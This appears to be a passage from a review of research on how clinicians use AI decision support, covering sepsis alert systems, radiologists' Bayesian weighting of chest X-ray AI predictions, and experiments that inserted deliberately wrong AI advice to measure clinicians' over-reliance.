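| False alerts | 936 | 982 |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 10% |

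Both hospitals could have the same sensitivity and specificity, but a nurse at the first would find sepsis in nearly one in three alerts, and a nurse at the second in one in ten. In practice, specificity varies too. The health system with the lowest prevalence in the 2026 study had a higher positive predictive value than Michigan (20% versus 13%) because the model's specificity was higher there (96% versus 83%).

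Prevalence is even lower if the outcome is whether a patient develops sepsis within the next four hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. On that measure, only 2% to 4% of the second version's above-threshold scores were correct. If 2% of alerts are correct and alerts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row will be false is 36%.

People respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones, a pattern known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model's errors. Low response is common for other tools too. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier studies of alerts and similar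 tools typically reported response rates of 6% to 45%.

A low response rate limits how much a better model can achieve. If a model flags 33% of patients with sepsis and staff respond to 13% of its alerts, whether or not the alerts are correct, they will respond to an alert for about 4% of the patients with sepsis. Raising the sensitivity to 60% would bring that to only 8%. Hospitals can interrupt staff less often by silencing repeat alerts for some hours or by interrupting them only for the most serious alerts. AI Consult, a tool for Kenyan clinics, does the latter by separating red alerts from yellow ones. Silencing repeats doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

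### TREWS: alerts that doctors answered

TREWS had a much higher response rate. When it raised an alert, a doctor or other qualified clinician could open a page showing the system's analysis and record whether the patient had sepsis. A preprint by Henry and colleagues, published in final form in 2022, covers its use from April 2018 to March 2020.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits and stays screened | 469,419 | |
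| Flagged by TREWS | 31,591 | 6.7% of those screened |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 28,243 | 89% of those flagged |
| Evaluated within three hours | 22,982 | 73% of those flagged |
| Alerts that a clinician confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 | 38% of those evaluated |

The 89% measures adoption, because a clinician who opened an alert and dismissed it counts as having evaluated it. The confirmations come closer to measuring adherence. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on patients who had sepsis according to a later check of the records. The researchers' counts imply that clinicians confirmed only about 25% of the evaluated alerts on patients who did not, so they weren't confirming alerts indiscriminately. *r* and *s* can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody recorded what the clinicians thought before the alert, and early treatment may have kept some patients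 from meeting the definition of sepsis used in the later check.

Accuracy probably contributed to the high response. TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, and about 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The corresponding figures for the first Epic model at Michigan were 33% and 12%. TREWS did better even though sepsis was rarer among the patients it screened (2.1% against 7%), but the two studies used different definitions and patient groups. The developers had also accepted a delay to make alerts more believable. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians at one of the hospitals, reports that after staff feedback, the system raised an alert only once there was a sign of organ damage.

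But responses varied widely even though clinicians were using the same system. When patients had sepsis, emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert within three hours, and so were clinicians who had recently dealt with one. Familiarity may have made these clinicians more willing to respond, or they may already have been more inclined to respond. Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue. Prompt evaluation was more strongly associated with the clinician's characteristics than with the patient's.

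The patient's condition mattered more once a clinician had opened the alert. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians had dismissed 712 (29%) of 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts on patients with sepsis who went on to receive a substantial course of antibiotics. Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, and for patients who were younger, lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. An alert is most useful when the doctor would otherwise miss the diagnosis, but those are often the cases in which it looks least convincing. An offline test gives correct alerts on obvious and puzzling cases equal weight, so it overstates the benefit if doctors mostly accept the alerts on obvious cases.

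### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. In the adoption study, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly.

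These patients were not randomised. All of them had an alert, and the comparison groups them by what the clinician did next, which depends on the patient. A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, half are obvious cases, of whom 10% die, and half are puzzling cases, of whom 20% die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for obvious cases and 40% of the alerts for puzzling ones.

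| | Obvious cases | Puzzling cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert promptly confirmed | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Alert not promptly confirmed | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the confirmed group even though the alert saved nobody. Statistical adjustment would remove this difference if the records included exactly how obvious each case was. They include symptoms and test results, but not how a patient looked to the doctor at the bedside, or whether the ward was too busy to answer the alert or treat the patient quickly. Dismissing alerts for severely ill patients would also widen the gap, by leaving more of the sickest patients in the comparison group.

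The association may still reflect a real benefit, because an alert could plausibly save lives by prompting earlier antibiotics. But a hospital without TREWS could not expect mortality to fall by 3.3 points just by installing it. Johns Hopkins has a financial interest in the system through a licence agreement with Bayesian Health. Suchi Saria, one of the study's leaders, is affiliated with the company.

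### Trials of alerts and of who receives them

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing similar patients cared for with and without alerts, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning systems and found only three that measured effects on care or patients. One was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, which randomised groups instead of individual patients. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

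Some hospitals send the alert to someone assigned to respond to it. In Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to escalate. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, report that this approach was associated with faster antibiotics. They also describe Telesepsis, which combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. The share of patients with sepsis who received every step of a standard treatment package rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments could have contributed, and it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra staff.

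The effect of the first Epic model may have depended a lot on how hospitals used it. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model. But *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration using a provider and pharmacist facing sepsis early warning system* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department that sent the model's warning to a pharmacist as well as to the treating clinicians. Among 598 patients, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. A hospital that knew only the model's AUC of 0.63 would probably not have expected that result. However, emergency patients may be easier for such models than patients already on a ward. The trial also had no group in which the warning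 went only to the treating clinicians, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pharmacist.

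## Radiologists given AI predictions for chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists estimated how likely a patient was to have a given condition, with and without an AI's prediction. Hospital records can show whether a doctor responded to an alert, but not what she thought before she saw it. The experiment recorded both, and the researchers compared how far the prediction moved each estimate with how far it should have moved it. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they did respond to its predictions, but their estimates became no more accurate on average.

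### How the experiment worked

The paper first circulated in 2023. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition on a list. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

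Radiologists read X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. For each possible diagnosis, the radiologist gave a probability on a slider and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Ideally, the same radiologist would read the same X-ray with and without AI, but she might remember her first answer. The researchers therefore used three designs with different weaknesses.

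| | Radiologists | Patients each | How they used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without AI, then with it |

Most of these diagnoses have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every case, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel.

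The participants agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays for Stanford. This suggests that the experiment did not lower their performance, although the mammography research found that radiologists can perform worse in experiments than in the clinic. Offering some participants a chance to win $120 for accuracy made no significant difference.

### An accurate AI that did not help on average

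The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On its own, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and did better than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided estimate would reach 0.88. Someone who saw only these figures would expect most radiologists to benefit from the AI.

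But the 78% figure depends on who defines the right answer. When the researchers used the average judgment of the other participants instead of the panel's, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists.

The table shows how AI predictions and patient history changed the radiologists' estimates. If a radiologist gives a probability of 30% for a condition the panel counts as present, her estimate is 70 percentage points from the panel's judgment.

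| | Average with the X-ray alone | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Distance from the panel's verdict | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |

The AI moved the radiologists' estimates towards its own without moving them closer to the panel's. The margin of error is small enough to make an improvement of more than about half a point unlikely. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use new information and had useful information that the AI lacked.

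On average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the AI gave a probability below 20%, seeing it brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions. Seeing the AI's prediction also improved assessments when radiologists had been unsure on their own, and worsened them when radiologists had been confident that the condition was absent.

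Uncertain predictions should not have made the radiologists less accurate, because someone who knows how informative a prediction is can give it little or no weight.

### What an ideal reader would do with the prediction

A Bayesian reader revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.25. She multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, which is how many times as common that prediction is among patients with the condition as among patients without it.

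Agarwal and colleagues add two weights to this rule to describe how real radiologists depart from it:

New odds = (own odds)^*d* × (likelihood ratio)^*b*

For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* both equal 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with her own judgment, a pattern the researchers call automation neglect. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88.

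Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 20%, and the AI gives a high prediction with a likelihood ratio of 16. A Bayesian's odds would rise from 0.25 to 4, a probability of 80%. If the radiologist weights her own judgment correctly but has a *b* of 0.26, her odds rise only to about 0.51, a probability of 34%, and she probably still won't act.

Underweighting the AI's prediction loses some of its benefit, but it can't explain why the AI made some estimates worse. The researchers prove that if someone makes only this error, with *d* equal to 1, seeing the prediction never makes her decisions worse on average. She changes her decision less often than a Bayesian would, but whenever she does, a Bayesian would make the same change.

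### Counting the same shadow twice

The other error, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect, concerns the likelihood ratio itself. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their judgments overlap. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence counts the shared information twice, whereas a Bayesian would count only what the prediction adds to what she has already seen.

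Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity and the AI's probabilities are accurate. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 40% chance of an opacity. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and her estimate should stay at 40%. But she might treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Because 40% is well above the 15% base rate, the prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 and raise her estimate to 72%.

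The table adds a case in which she had estimated 60%. The last column uses the values of *b* and *d* estimated from the experiment.

| Her own estimate | AI's prediction | What she should conclude | If she treats the AI as independent | If she also underweights it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 72% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | Between 40% and 60% | 85% | 67% |

In the second case, the AI's prediction of 40% is lower than her own estimate of 60%, so she should become less worried. Instead, she becomes more worried, because she compares the AI's prediction with the average patient's 15% rather than with her own estimate.

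The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, whereas a Bayesian's would have fallen. Of the models Agarwal and colleagues compared, the one with both errors fitted the data best, and only that one reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice. It also found that people underweight the AI, both in that experiment and in a reanalysis of the radiologists' data.

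The two errors partly offset each other. In the first row of the table, double counting alone would take the radiologist to 72%, but underweighting the AI keeps the figure at 50%. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them how the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, could therefore make their decisions worse.

An offline test can't measure *b* or *d*. But before anyone used the tool, a developer who also had radiologists' unaided estimates for the same X-rays could identify the predictions most likely to mislead them.

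### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

If radiologists combine their judgment with the AI's so poorly, a hospital might do better to give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for assigning airspace opacity cases. It uses the AI's prediction to decide whether a case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

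When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better without its prediction than with it. The best policy therefore rarely had a radiologist and the AI work on the same case. Even when missing a diagnosis was so costly that radiologists' time hardly mattered, the AI decided about half the cases, and radiologists decided most of the rest without seeing its prediction. This policy led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 per case compared with having radiologists read every case alone.

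The result depends on the radiologists' errors. If radiologists were Bayesian and missed diagnoses were weighted heavily, the best policy would have a radiologist use the AI's prediction in most cases. Training or experience might bring real radiologists closer to Bayesian judgment, but they got no feedback during the experiment that could have taught them when to trust the AI.

The calculation also treats one condition at a time. A radiologist normally checks a chest X-ray for many things, so letting the AI rule out an opacity saves no time if she still has to look for a fracture or a collapsed lung. The saving is realistic only when the referring doctor has a single question. The share of cases the AI should decide may also depend on whose judgment counts as correct, since the AI's lead over the radiologists did.

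Radiologists might also read differently if they knew the AI was handling the easy cases. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test it. The experiment also doesn't rule out that radiologists can use an AI's output well. In Germany's PRAIM study, alerts led radiologists to cancers they had first passed over. That system alerted them only to the cases it rated most suspicious, while CheXpert gave a probability for every patient, including the uncertain predictions that made radiologists' readings worse.

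### Who gained and who lost

About half of the radiologists (48%) did better with the AI on the two main findings. A hospital that could identify them in advance could give the tool only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists would benefit, using data from 140 of them on 15 findings.

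A radiologist's error was the distance in points between their probability and the panel's average probability. Across all the findings, the AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. This range is wide, since the radiologists' unaided errors averaged between 6 and 14 points. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a reduction of 5.6 points to an increase of 8.9.

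Yu and colleagues could not reliably predict how AI assistance would affect a radiologist from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology or past use of AI tools. When they combined all three, the radiologists they expected to gain more reduced their error by 0.07 points on average, less than the 0.09 for those they expected to gain less. A perfect predictor would have separated a group that improved by 0.47 points from one that got worse by 0.36. The size of the AI's error on a case was a better predictor, because radiologists tended to do worse when that error was large.

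### Regression to the mean

Chance alone can make weaker radiologists appear to gain more from an accurate AI, as they do in a simple analysis of the data. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a typical error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on either. On the cases they read alone, one is unlucky and averages an error of 12 points, while the other is lucky and averages 8. With the AI, both average 10. The AI then appears to have helped the seemingly weaker radiologist by 2 points and harmed the other by 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

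Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, each additional point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points more benefit from the AI, and the relationship was highly significant. With separate cases, it was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

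The same objection applies to one result from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. They sorted the cases by the radiologists' unaided readings and then used those same readings as the comparison. Since most patients don't have the condition, a radiologist who happens to give an unusually low probability will usually look accurate. Her next reading will tend to be higher and look worse, with or without AI, which could account for some of the pattern.

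Chance variation between readings does not undermine the finding that uncertain predictions did harm, because the AI's prediction for an X-ray does not vary in this way. The researchers also used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct for this variation when they estimated *b* and *d*.

### Knowing how good one is

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and added a further trait, calibration. He counted a radiologist as well calibrated if her average confidence was close to her accuracy. By this measure, someone who is 90% confident on average is perfectly calibrated if she is right 90% of the time.

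Across the 15 findings, radiologists' average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, a one-standard-deviation difference in calibration was associated with 0.5 percentage points more improvement from the AI. Among those with similar calibration, radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate improved by 0.7 points more. Martin measured each radiologist's traits on cases other than the one used to measure improvement, so simple regression to the mean doesn't explain these results.

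The finding is plausible, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but it is fragile. The link with calibration fell just short of statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, and neither link was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists. An earlier paper that Martin co-wrote found that the same traits predicted gains in an experiment with online participants, which makes a fluke less likely. For now, a hospital that wants to know which of its radiologists will benefit would do best to test them with the tool, as Yu and colleagues recommend.

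### When the AI explains itself

CheXpert gave only probabilities, and an explanation might help clinicians judge when to follow a prediction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician, who estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. The participants first worked alone, then saw the AI's estimate, and finally saw its estimate with an explanation, which showed parts of earlier images that resembled the new one.

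| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the AI's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| AI alone | 9.4 days |

The AI's estimates helped the clinicians a great deal, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment, probably because clinicians don't normally judge fetal age by eye. Even so, they would have done better if they had copied the AI every time.

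The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with them. One clinician agreed with the AI on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found that age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had improved more, but a hospital can't know in advance who will find them helpful.

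With ten participants, the study could have detected only very strong predictors, so it adds little to the evidence that experience doesn't matter. It is better evidence that an average can hide opposite reactions to the same explanation.

### Differences that last for years

These experiments lasted a few sessions, and clinicians might use an AI in more similar ways as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and marked the suspicious area.

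Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Even after five years, some rejected half of the positive results while others accepted nearly all. Again, how often radiologists agreed with the AI was not clearly related to their experience. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to reject a positive result.

The study has no record of what each radiologist would have decided alone, so it can't show whether those who reject half of the AI's positive results are missing clots or catching false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the AI's gradual introduction to estimate its effect on diagnostic skill and patients' health.

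Radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's positive results over time. The rate fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. The developer also improved the software's display during the study, which could have made positive results more convincing. A test of how these radiologists relied on the AI in its first months would have poorly predicted how they relied on it a year later.

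## Experiments that put deliberate errors into AI advice to clinicians

An accurate AI rarely makes mistakes, so researchers could wait a long time to see how clinicians handle them. Some researchers instead write the advice themselves, make part of it wrong on purpose, and count how often clinicians follow the wrong part. In most of these experiments, wrong advice often misled clinicians, but in one large study dermatologists hardly responded to the AI at all.

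### False suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the best-known of these experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists judge 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists judged about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports corresponding figures of 82.3% and 45.5%.

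The two groups did about equally well with right suggestions, so a test without errors would not have shown the difference between them. But the drop in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions does not measure over-reliance exactly, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have been right 65% of the time without help, right suggestions raised her accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45, so only 45 points of the 60-point drop are harm.

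The figures also don't show whether such a tool would do harm overall, because that depends on how often it is wrong. An inexperienced radiologist with these two accuracy rates would be right 62% of the time if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and 77% of the time if 5% were wrong.

### Advice labelled as human or AI

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight cases with an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

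The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, so their ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that they would rely on it less. Similarly, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that internal medicine faculty in a randomised study adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human had written them. By contrast, the online participants in the algorithm appreciation experiments gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's.

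Whether the advice was right mattered far more than how it was labeled. With wrong advice, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower among radiologists and about 38 points lower among the other doctors. The errors were most damaging in cases involving known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. This was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors. Two cases are too few to show that some doctors are especially easy to mislead. Radiologists were wrong in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each of them had the same 50% chance of error, 25% would have been wrong both times by chance. The same calculation gives 39% for the other doctors. Both figures are close to the observed rates, which may be why Gaube and colleagues found no characteristic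 that predicted who was susceptible.

### Dermatologists who hardly changed their minds

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, got a very different result. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated from 0 to 100 how likely each lesion was to be malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

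Dermatologists switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right (*r* = 0.10 in the formula for team accuracy), and they kept their correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong (*s* = 0.86). Their average accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

The researchers' counts also show how much an unaided first answer matters for measuring over-reliance.

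| Share of answers that were correct | Lesions with right advice | Lesions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the advice | 67% | 51% |
| After seeing the advice | 70% | 44% |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by seven points. From the second row alone, the drop would appear to be 26 or 27 points, but the dermatologists were already 16 points worse on those five lesions before they saw any advice. The researchers had picked the five at random, and these lesions happened to be hard. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment has only the equivalent of the second row, but its 60-point drop is too large to be mostly due to harder cases.

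The scoring made the dermatologists look somewhat less willing to follow the AI than they were. Küper and colleagues counted a rating as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. If a dermatologist first rates a malignant lesion 20 and the AI rates it 80, she has to move more than two thirds of the way towards the AI's rating before her answer counts as corrected. If the ratings are reversed, moving one third of the way makes her right answer count as wrong. This could explain why the dermatologists seem to have followed wrong advice slightly more readily (14%) than right advice (10%). It can't explain the low reliance, because on average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

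### Why the dermatologists were different

The dermatologists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study received the advice together with the case. Gaube and colleagues suggest that advice shown at the start may lead doctors to look for features that confirm it. A dermatologist who has already given a rating may instead defend that rating.

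But giving their own answer before seeing the AI's advice was not enough to protect general practitioners (GPs) from its errors. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a survey in which 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Their accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8% after they saw correct advice. If hardly anyone abandoned a correct answer, about half of the wrong first answers must have changed. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with it. Those who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

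Expertise is therefore probably a large part of the explanation. Küper and colleagues' participants averaged 15 years in dermatology, and those with more experience relied on the AI less. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI assistance improved accuracy least for dermatologists and most for non-dermatologists. Specialists who rely on AI less avoid some of the harm of wrong advice but also miss some of the benefit of right advice, much like the national security professionals who ignored an algorithm's forecasts.

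The dermatologists knew that the AI erred on one lesion in five, which may also have made them cautious. But on their own they erred on more than one in three, so knowing the AI's error rate should have made them less cautious than they were. No experiment has varied the order, the stated accuracy and the participants' expertise separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

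Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the AI from giving those doses automatically. The research team had written the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous.

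The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which a physician let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior opinion. Those physicians may not have noticed a problem, since physicians asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. Asking could still protect the patient if a senior colleague caught the mistake.

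After each physician decided on one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the decision. Two junior physicians withdrew their objections to an unsafe dose. A test with one clinician alone at a screen would not detect this kind of influence, although two cases are too few to estimate how common it is.

These physicians resisted wrong advice better than most participants in the other experiments, and one likely reason is the size of the errors. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe doses as extreme overdoses or underdoses, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of them that physicians stopped. A physician can recognise a wildly wrong dose without working out the right one. A subtle mark on an X-ray is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes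 harder to verify. Festor and colleagues also told the physicians that the AI had done well on past records but had never been tested on live patients, which gave them a reason for caution.

### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people who follow wrong advice at first stop once they see the results, in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients with an invented disease, and an AI had supposedly labelled each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups.

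In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The recoveries in the table are those expected from the average treatment rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug works (correct rating 50)** | | |
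| Patients treated, out of 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Expected recoveries, out of 30 | 19 | 14 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Drug is useless (correct rating 0)** | | |
| Patients treated, out of 30 | 23 | 11 |
| Expected recoveries, out of 30 | 21 | 21 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the labels looked right because more of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, but this happened only because the physicians had treated more of them. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two groups. Each physician also had only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group from whom to learn what happened without the drug.

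This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often and physicians left about 26 of the 60 patients untreated. The physicians still rated the drug as fairly effective, and rated it about 20 points higher for the patients the AI had recommended it for. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people who often give a treatment and often see patients recover come to believe that the treatment causes the recovery.

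Only part of this is reliance on the AI. The physicians also rated a useless drug 47 for patients whom the AI had called less sensitive, a mistake about cause and effect that the label did not suggest. The same researchers had found a similar pattern among members of the public in an experiment that did not present the labels as coming from an AI, so the AI's authority may have added little.

Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of their first few decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

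*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases, with wrong recommendations in 11 of them. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points for their decision. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 84% of the right ones, although on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher.

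The 21 cases covered different conditions, so learning that the AI had been wrong about one patient helped little with the next. Participants could learn from the feedback only that the AI was unreliable in general. To tell which recommendations to reject, they needed medical knowledge that the feedback did not provide.

### Explaining predictions

Festor and colleagues, looking back at experiments that used written patient cases, report that explanations of AI models' output did not help physicians identify biased models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran one such experiment in 2023, a randomised survey using cases of hospitalised patients, to test whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's flawed reasoning. The survey included systematically biased models. Such models err consistently, for example by overestimating the risk of a disease in one group of patients, so an explanation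 could in principle reveal the bias.

Eye-tracking in the intensive care simulation suggests one reason. The 19 physicians whose gaze the researchers could record fixated on the AI's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. But they did not look more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and the monitor. They seem to have judged the dose against what they already knew. An explanation can help only if clinicians consult it when something looks wrong, and even then it may make a bad prediction more persuasive.

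Developers cannot assume from these studies that adding explanations will reduce over-reliance. The evidence also doesn't show that every kind of explanation is useless, since clinicians in the ultrasound study reacted to theirs in opposite ways.

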